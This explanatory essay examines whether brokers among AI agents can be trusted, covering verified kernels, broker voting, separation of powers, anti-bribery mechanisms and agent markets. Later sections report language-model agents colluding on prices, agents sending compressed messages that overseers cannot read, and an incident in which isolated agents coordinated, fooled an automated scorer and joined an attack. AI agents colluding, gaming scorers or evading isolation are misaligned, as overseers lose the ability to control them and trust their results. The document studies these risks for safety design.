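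A proof that a broker follows its rule also doesn't show that the rule is good. *The Proof*, by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, warns that proofs establish "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". Klein and colleagues left the policy for allocating memory out of the kernel, so they only had to prove that the mechanism works, not that the policy makes sense. They acknowledge that people still have to trust whichever program sets the policy.

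For the wholesaler, a proof could show that the winner pays exactly the second-highest bid and that the accounts always balance. It could also show that a broker always gives the job to the agent with the highest score, even when most of that score is inflation. A proof that the broker fairly decides who caused a half-empty van would first need a complete specification of fair blame, which nobody knows how to write.

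### Five brokers instead of one

When a decision needs judgement, several brokers can vote on it, so that an attacker has to capture more than one. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of capturing each of five brokers, independently, and decisions need three votes. The chance of capturing a majority is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.009.

If all five are copies of one model and fail together, the chance is still 0.1. If half of each broker's risk comes from a weakness they all share, the chance is about 0.05. Independence is harder to achieve here than in majority voting against accidental errors, because an attacker can search for a weakness that all the brokers share.

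Requiring more votes makes it harder to force a bad decision through, but easier to block a good one. The table uses the same five independent brokers.

| Votes required | Chance that the attacker can force a decision | Chance that the attacker can block every decision |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

The wholesaler might reasonably require four votes to remove an agent permanently but only three to approve the day's routes, because the vans have to leave on time.

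These figures assume a reliable vote counter. Without one, the brokers have to agree among themselves, and a captured broker can tell each of the others something different. Computer scientists call this problem Byzantine agreement. In 1980 Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved that a group with f such members can reach agreement only if it has at least 3f + 1 members in total.

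Three brokers aren't enough if one of them may be captured. Suppose broker A announces who has won the computing time. C hears from A that the planner won, but B tells C that A named the forecaster. Either A or B is lying, and C can't tell which. With a fourth broker, D, the three that heard A can compare reports and accept the majority version. If A lied, B, C and D all compare the same three reports and reach the same answer. If B lied about what A told it, C and D still have two matching reports against one.

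The bound assumes that captured brokers can do anything, while messages between honest brokers arrive unaltered and within a known time. It also assumes that recipients know who sent each message but can't prove to anyone else what it contained. If brokers can sign messages with unforgeable signatures, B can prove to C what A sent, and a smaller group is enough. But if message delays have no known limit, the group needs at least 3f + 1 brokers even with signatures.

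With this requirement, protection takes many more brokers. Five brokers can tolerate only one capture, and the attacker has about an 8% chance of capturing two or more. Four brokers also tolerate one, with a 5% chance of failure, so adding the fifth makes the group less safe. Getting the chance of failure below 1% takes 13 brokers. A simple vote counter running on a verified kernel may be a better choice, since engineers can specify vote counting completely.

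Neither arrangement protects against a false report that every broker receives.

### Separation of powers

Another way to divide a broker is to give its jobs to different components. In *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, Ruan (2026) criticizes systems in which one agent plans its work, carries it out and judges the result, and proposes separate branches for making rules, executing tasks and adjudicating. In the delivery system, one component would set the daily budget, another would split the computing time, and a third would check the plan before any van left. Ruan would write the rules into programs on a blockchain, run the work on hardware that isolates it, and send disputes to a collectively run tribunal.

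The benefit depends on which component an attacker captures. If an attacker has an independent 10% chance of capturing each component, the chance of capturing both the one that splits the time and the one that checks the split is only 1%. But an attacker who captures the rule-maker can change the rules to allow a bad split, and the other two components will then enforce it. Changes to the rules therefore need more protection than everyday decisions.

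Ruan's working paper has not been peer reviewed, and its case study of international payments describes a design without testing it. In the companion paper *Governance by Design*, Ruan (2026) concedes that hostile agents will treat such institutions as constraints to get around. The framework specifies which institutions a society of agents should have, but doesn't predict that agents will obey them.

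The companion paper also applies a checklist of 64 institutional functions to OpenClaw, an ecosystem of agents that people run independently on the internet, and finds evidence of at most 19% of them. The checklist comes from the sociologist Talcott Parsons's theory of human societies, so the score might be low partly because agents don't need everything on it.

### Making bribes hard to agree on

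A separate checker is of little use if the component it checks can bribe it. In *Turning Bribes into Lemons*, Stapenhurst and Clausen (2026) look for the cheapest way to prevent this. In their example, a developer will make £10 million from a hotel if an auditor destroys evidence that the hotel would harm local wildlife. The regulator could promise the auditor £10.1 million for the evidence, more than the developer could afford to offer. This works but costs £10.1 million every time the auditor produces evidence.

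In their alternative, the regulator sends the auditor and the developer each a secret random number between 0 and 1. If the auditor reports evidence, the regulator compares the numbers and pays £10.1 million to whichever of them has a number at least twice the other's. Half the time neither does, so the average cost is £5.05 million.

Suppose the two consider hiding the evidence and splitting the £10 million equally. Someone who drew almost 1 has nearly an even chance of winning the prize. That chance is worth about £5.05 million, more than a £5 million share of the bribe, so this person refuses. Anyone still willing to deal must have a number below about 0.99. A player with 0.99 now has an even chance of beating any partner who would accept, so this player refuses too. The same reasoning rules out the next-highest numbers, and so on down, until nobody accepts. Willingness to deal becomes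 a sign of a low number, which makes the deal less attractive to the other player.

This simple version fails if a third party, such as a criminal gang, collects both numbers and enforces a more complicated deal. The full version therefore also makes the required margin random, at the same average cost. Stapenhurst and Clausen prove that essentially no cheaper mechanism blocks all such deals, and that the cost falls as the number of potential witnesses rises.

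The mechanism still needs a trusted dealer to draw the numbers, keep them secret and pay the prizes. This job is much simpler than judging evidence, so it is a better candidate for a small verified core. But the players must not be able to prove their numbers to each other or commit to not looking at them. Both might be easier for AI agents than for people, for example if the agents can inspect each other's records or filter their own incoming messages.

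### A mediated market under attack

Ng and Shen (2026) tested a rule-bound broker in a simulated market in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*. Each of 18 language-model agents could produce one of three goods but benefited only from consuming the other two. An agent lost 1 point for each unit it made and gained 3 for each unit it consumed of a good it needed. The agent that accepted a trade offer could take the other's goods and deliver nothing.

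The mediator was software that carried out trades. The agents voted on its rules at the start and then chose for each trade whether to use it. If both sides used it, neither could cheat. Ng and Shen compared this arrangement with seven others over 200 rounds and added, in stages, 16 agents that always cheated.

| Arrangement | Honest agents' total score |
|---|---|
| Mediator | 1,556 |
| Agents choose new trading partners | 1,352 |
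| Automatic warnings, fines and suspensions | 1,288 |
| Communication only | 1,209 |
| Binding contracts | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 1,105 |
| Complaints to an adjudicator | 852 |
| Agents pay to punish others | 685 |

The researchers then replaced the simple cheats with language-model attackers, whose instructions they revised several times. The most damaging version spread claims about other agents' motives that nobody could check, and flooded the market with tempting offers. It reduced the honest agents' total score by 13.3%, to 1,350. Trades between honest agents fell by 28.5% during the first 50 rounds of the attack. The mediator could guarantee a trade only after two agents had agreed to it, so it couldn't help when agents didn't trust each other enough to agree.

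The 13.3% figure is measured against a market with simple attackers, not one without attackers. It is also uncertain, because each condition had only one run. One early version of the attack raised the honest agents' score by 14%. Ng and Shen suggest that those attackers gave the others more opportunities to trade, but a difference of that size could also be due to chance.

Nobody attacked the mediator, which is the more important limitation for judging whether a broker can be trusted. It ran as part of the simulation, and no agent could bribe it, mislead it about the terms of a trade or change its code. The study therefore gives some evidence that a simple, honest broker is useful among hostile agents, but it doesn't test whether such a broker would stay honest.

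### Costs in speed, money and flexibility

An ascending auction takes longer than a sealed-bid auction. If the price rises from 50 to 60 one coin at a time, two bidders have to give about 20 replies in total instead of two sealed bids, and each reply could be a call to a language model. Akbarpour and Li note that some advertising auctions have to finish within milliseconds, which rules out several rounds of bidding. Five brokers that each judge the same dispute also cost about five times as much to run as one, and using models from different vendors to reduce shared weaknesses means maintaining all of them.

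Safeguards can also discourage the activity they protect. In Ng and Shen's market, agents completed 12,563 trades when they could only communicate, 8,330 with the mediator, and 2,717 under binding contracts. The contracts added several steps to every trade, and honest agents gained little from penalties they didn't expect to need.

Verified systems are harder to change. Heiser recommends building on seL4 with a toolkit called the Microkit, which requires designers to specify all the programs and the connections between them before the system starts. This suits cars and aircraft, but not a market like Economy of Minds, which keeps creating and removing agents. Genode is a more flexible toolkit, but it has no comparable proofs.

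The wholesaler could therefore use a sealed-bid auction and a published ledger to allocate each morning's computing time, where a bad decision causes at most a day's extra driving. It could keep the slower vote among brokers built on different models for changing the rules or permanently removing an agent. Credit assignment doesn't fit either arrangement well, because it happens after every delivery and often needs judgement. As a compromise, a simple rule could assign credit each day and several brokers could review a random sample, but small errors in the rule could still affect what the agents learn before a review finds them.

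## Agents without a broker: collusion and concentration of power

Designers who distrust every kind of broker could leave it out. In the delivery system, the forecaster and the planner would trade computing time directly, so neither could get extra time by misleading a broker. This removes one target for corruption, but the agents can still collude, and one of them can acquire a broker's powers without being appointed.

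### When collusion is easy

In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which adapts part of his 2019 report, Drexler argues that collusion between AI systems depends on conditions that designers can change. He is answering a common objection to using AI systems to check one another, that very capable systems would cooperate against people. He recalls that Marvin Minsky urged him to publish his idea around 1990.

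| Condition | Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when | Copies of one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Few agents have to take part | Many have to take part | Either, since copies are cheap to add |
| Defectors | Partial collusion is enough | One defector can ruin it | Depends on the task, but copies may all decide alike |
| Similarity | Agents share a history and goals | Histories differ and goals conflict | Easier, unless designers give the copies opposing goals |
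| Communication | Any pair can talk freely | Information flows through few channels | Either |
| Decisions | Agents decide repeatedly and see each other's actions | Each agent decides once and sees little | Either, but a market makes collusion easier |
| Shared knowledge | All the agents know that these conditions hold | They lack this knowledge | Probably easier, since each copy can guess how the others reason |

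Adding agents does most to prevent collusion when any one of them can ruin the scheme and they decide independently. Suppose a planner pads its costs, and any one of ten inspectors could expose it. If each inspector has a 10% chance of reporting the padding, all ten stay silent about 35% of the time. With 50 inspectors, that falls to about 0.5%. But if the inspectors are copies that always make the same choice, the chance of silence is 90% however many there are. Designers can try to make the copies act more independently by rewarding inspectors for the errors they find, though this may not override every tendency they share from training.

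Designers can still restrict the channels between copies, because sharing weights doesn't give them a way to communicate. Donald Hobson, replying to Ngo's essay on groups of AGIs, says a narrow channel forces agents to send only the most important information, which helps people see what matters. But he adds that it also rewards agents for compressing their messages, and well-compressed messages look like noise to anyone who can't decode them. Copies may also need fewer messages than unrelated agents would, because each can work out what it would do in another's place.

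A market makes one of these conditions hard to avoid. A language model keeps no memory between calls unless someone supplies it, but agents that trade need to know past prices and their own balances. A public ledger helps bidders catch a dishonest auctioneer, but it also lets colluding agents check that their partners are keeping to the deal.

Drexler argues that good engineering tends to produce the conditions that make collusion hard. Designers already want few connections between components, and the narrow roles he proposes for language models come with separate critics, limited information and no memory between tasks. However, he is discussing systems that answer questions while people choose between plans, so his argument supports the modular design better than it supports a society of agents that trade repeatedly and keep what they earn.

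### Two sellers and a high price

Agents can cooperate through prices alone. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for two competing firms. They told each agent to maximize its firm's long-run profit, but didn't suggest cooperating or mention that the rival was also a computer program. In each of 300 rounds, each agent set a price, then saw both prices and its own firm's sales and profit. It could also see up to 100 past rounds and the notes it had written to itself in the previous round.

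If the firms charge p₁ and p₂, the first firm sells

100 × e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

units, and each unit costs 1 to make. The competitive price is the one at which neither firm could earn more in a single round by changing its own price. This formula gives the following profits per round:

| Prices | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|
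| Both charge 1.47, the competitive price | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| Both charge 1.92, the price a monopolist would choose | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| The first firm cuts its price to 1.66, and the second stays at 1.92 | 41.2 | 20.1 |

A firm that cuts its price from the monopoly level gains about 7 for one round. If its rival retaliates and both end up at the competitive price, the firm then loses about 11 in every later round. An agent that cares about long-run profit and expects retaliation therefore has a reason to keep its price high, even without an agreement.

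Fish and colleagues ran the experiment 21 times with each of two prompts, and both led to prices above the competitive level. The first prompt included a warning against actions that reduce profitability, and the second included a note that a lower price usually brings more sales. Although the first contained nothing about collusion, it led to much higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and to profits close to a monopolist's.

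The agents' notes help explain the result. Of 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such notes affected prices, the researchers returned to early rounds of each run and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices. Agents also tended to respond to a rival's price cut by lowering their own prices for several rounds, as human cartels do in economic theory.

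The main data are from December 2023 and January 2024, but the August 2026 revision of the paper reports similar results with GPT-5.2. It also reports similar results for firms that use different pricing algorithms, which suggests that the sellers don't have to be copies of one another. Similar behaviour appeared in first-price auctions, so adding an honest auctioneer wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. But a market with two sellers and no newcomers is the easiest case for collusion, and the experiment doesn't show how many sellers it would take to bring prices down.

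Agents can also cooperate by avoiding competition with each other. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language-model agents chose how much of several goods to produce and divided the market among themselves. Two planners in the delivery system might do the same, one serving the northern shops and the other the southern ones. The wholesaler would then pay more for both sets of routes, although neither planner had lied or broken a rule.

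### A group with coordinators nobody appointed

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a much larger case. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The agents had separate tasks in a security test, but many were impossible, and the agents worked together on ways to fool the test's automated scorer. OpenAI had put none of them in charge, but one agent sent about 10% of all work assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that could be traced back to it.

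The incident shows that agents can get around limits on communication and that a group without an appointed leader can develop coordinators. It is weaker evidence about agents with competing interests, because these agents faced the same obstacle and some risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the group. Most were also copies of one model. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, writes that one internal model was the main one involved and a second accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. The investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour. The incident also can't show whether a broker would have prevented the attack, because there was none.

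### How wealth can create a centre

In a market, a centre can also form when one agent accumulates most of the money. Qian (2026), in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, tested this with three copies of Claude Opus 4.8 after publishing the predictions. In each of 40 rounds, the agents bet on which of eight possible states a simulated world was in. Each agent had a sensor for the same yes-or-no fact, which was true in four of the states. One sensor was always right, one was wrong 10% of the time, and one was wrong 25%. The agents shared the pooled bets in proportion to what each had bet on the correct state. In all five runs, the agent with the perfect sensor ended up with at least 99.9% of the money.

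A simple calculation shows why small advantages can have this effect. Suppose the agent with the 10% error rate spreads 90% of its money evenly over the four states that match its sensor's reading, and 10% over the other four. The agent with the perfect sensor spreads all its money evenly over the four states that match its own reading. The payout per coin is the same for both, so the first agent's wealth relative to the second's is multiplied by 0.9 when its sensor is right and by 0.1 when it is wrong. With four errors in 40 rounds, it is multiplied by

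0.9³⁶ × 0.1⁴ ≈ 0.000002.

The less informed agent ends up with about 1/440,000 of the other's wealth, although its sensor is right nine times out of ten. In the experiment, agents sometimes bet everything on one state, so a single error could ruin them.

The general rule is that if agents bet according to accurate beliefs, the difference in their average growth equals the difference in their information:

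Gₐ − G_b = Iₐ − I_b.

Here G is the average logarithm of the factor by which wealth grows each round, and I measures how much information an agent's signal gives about the true state. In a separate test, Qian found that the two sides of the equation never differed by more than 0.046, within the limit of 0.05 set in advance. The equation always holds for perfectly calibrated agents, so the result mainly shows that the model handled these probabilities well.

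The prediction that two agents with identical information would finish with equal wealth held in only two of the four runs that could be scored. The agents sometimes bet differently by chance, and one unlucky bet could eliminate an agent permanently. A market can therefore concentrate wealth in an agent that is no better than its rivals.

This was a very small experiment by one researcher with one model. Each agent could win only what others lost, and no newcomers could enter. Economy of Minds charges rent and keeps adding new agents, which may slow concentration. Some concentration is useful, because the wholesaler wants the best forecaster to win most of the forecasting work. The danger is that a rich forecaster can also outbid everyone for things unrelated to forecasting, such as the computing time its critics need.

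### Scarce resources and shared goals

An agent can also become a centre by controlling something the others need. Suppose only one agent has access to live traffic data. Three route planners each earn 10 coins a day with the data and 4 without it, so the agent can charge each of them almost 6. It then collects nearly 18 coins a day, while each planner keeps little more than 4. It can also refuse to serve one planner and favour another, so it can decide who gets to plan routes even though no one gave it that authority.

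Training can give separate agents a single goal. Suppose the forecaster and the planner waste time bargaining, so engineers train both to minimize the total cost of the day's deliveries. The agents may gradually lose their separate interests and behave like parts of a hierarchical program. They could serve the same goal and still remain specialized, since no single part can process everything efficiently. If one agent's original goal survives this training better than the other agents' goals do, it might become the goal of the whole system.

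It can be hard to tell when this has happened. Hobson doubts that there is a sharp boundary between one AI and many, but suggests two ways to tell them apart. One is to ask whether the parts treat each other as opponents, for example by acting randomly so that the others can't predict them. The other is to imagine cutting the cables between two groups of computers and ask whether both would still pursue goals. These tests can give different results. Two copies of a planner with the same goal would both keep pursuing it after the cut, so they are two AIs by the second test, but they would have no reason to treat each other as opponents, so they are one AI by the first.

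Shared goals could also make very large organizations more efficient. The computer scientist Wei Dai has argued that AGI will greatly increase economies of scale. Part of the management cost that limits the size of firms in Coase's theory comes from employees whose interests differ from the company's, and copies of an AGI that share one goal would avoid much of it. Tomašev and colleagues add that a coordinating AI could communicate with every member directly, without layers of managers.

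Ngo gives several reasons to doubt Dai's picture. He expects differences in intelligence between AGIs to matter more than the cost of coordinating them. People would also hesitate to give one AGI all their resources without knowing whether it shared their aims. If it served one person, handing it everything would make that person a dictator, which others would probably resist. He also expects AGI to make people rich enough to weaken the economic pressure to compete.

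These replies are strongest against a deliberate decision to put one AGI in charge. In Qian's market, one agent took almost everything even though no one had decided to put it in charge. Large differences in intelligence could even speed up concentration if the most capable agent keeps winning and can reinvest its earnings.

### Patchwork AGI and virtual agent economies

Collusion and concentration of power are more serious risks if the patchwork hypothesis of Tomašev and colleagues is right, because a society of agents might then become generally intelligent without anyone having planned it. In their example of a financial report, one agent finds news and company filings, another extracts the figures, and a third runs code to analyse them, while an orchestrator divides the work and writes the summary. None of them could produce the report alone.

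They expect cost to drive this, since a cheap specialist is often good enough and using the most capable model for everything would waste money. Standard ways for agents to find and message each other would make them easier to combine. The change could be gradual, or sudden if someone introduces a better orchestrator. It might not need an orchestrator if agents can find and buy each other's skills directly. People might not notice the change, because no single system would pass a test for AGI. The paper therefore recommends tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete and watching for stable clusters that exchange unusually large amounts of information.

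Part of the case for the hypothesis has weakened. The paper says that most models could not manage software tasks longer than three hours, but METR's later estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is about four times that. If single models keep improving, one might reach general ability before a patchwork does. The cost argument would still apply, because a business can prefer cheap specialists even when a general model could do the work.

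To make such a network safer, Tomašev and colleagues propose virtual agent economies, markets in which agents trade inside a controlled environment with monitored connections to the outside world. The proposal combines market rules with safety standards for individual agents, continuous monitoring, and outside regulation. They hope that if these layers fail for different reasons, one will catch what another misses. They also argue that visible transactions may be easier to regulate than the hidden reasoning of a single AGI.

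| Market rule | Problem it addresses | What someone has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Agents register an identity tied to a legal owner | Untraceable agents | Who may join, and who loses access |
| Agents deposit a bond before important work | Malicious or careless work | Whether an agent deserves to lose its bond |
| Agents pay for the costs they impose on others | Pollution of shared data | How large each cost is |
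| Trading slows or stops when risk indicators rise | Rapid chains of failures | Where to set the limits, and when to restart |
| Agents that gain too much power face checks and limits | Monopoly | How much power is too much |

For example, an agent that fills a shared database with near-copies of existing entries makes the database slower and less accurate for everyone. Under the proposal, an entry that is 95% redundant would cost a lot to add, while a new, verifiable one would cost little.

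A small charge of this kind might achieve nothing until it outweighs the profit from the harmful behaviour. Another of Qian's experiments found a similar threshold for a bonus. In it, 20 agents chose among 16 positions. One position paid the highest ordinary reward, and another, which the designer wanted them to choose, paid a bonus. Agents also earned more for staying near each other. Every agent moved to the intended position when the bonus exceeded the highest ordinary reward, but they usually stayed near the ordinary reward when the bonus was smaller. In a comparison that Qian labels exploratory, raising the bonus from 6 to 6.5 had no useful effect while the competing reward was 8.4, but cutting that reward to 2.4 moved all 20 agents to the intended position in all eight runs.

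### How the rules bring back a central authority

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge the strongest objection to their rules, which is that the rules need some centralized enforcement that powerful people or the patchwork AGI could capture. Whoever captured it could switch off the safeguards or use them as weapons. They conclude that the governors must remain "accountable and incorruptible", but designers shouldn't have to rely on that.

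Removing the broker from everyday trade therefore moves some of its jobs elsewhere. The market can route work and set prices, but someone still has to enforce the rules and settle disputes. Some decisions also need judgement. Ordinary software can release a payment when a file arrives, but it can't assess the quality of a market analysis. Under the proposal, AI judges make such decisions, and they too need protection from manipulation. Drexler's conditions also need someone to enforce them, by keeping the agents diverse and restricting their communication.

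This authority is arguably much narrower than a central broker's, because it doesn't have to know how to forecast demand or which planner suits which shops. Tomašev and colleagues also want several independent overseers and suggest that private auditors and insurers could compete to certify agents. Requiring a quorum for serious penalties would make it harder for one captured overseer to impose them alone. These measures help, but a shared weakness could still affect all the overseers, and competing auditors may attract customers by being lenient.

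The proposal keeps some of the triggers for an investigation hidden and changes them over time, because agents that knew exactly which pattern of trades triggered one could stay just below the limit. But agents can't check that an overseer is following a hidden rule, so they have to put more trust in the people or programs that apply it.

Even a narrow authority has a great deal of power if it can cancel an agent's identity and freeze its money, because it can then decide who takes part in the market. A captured registry could exclude every honest forecaster while the auctions still worked as designed.
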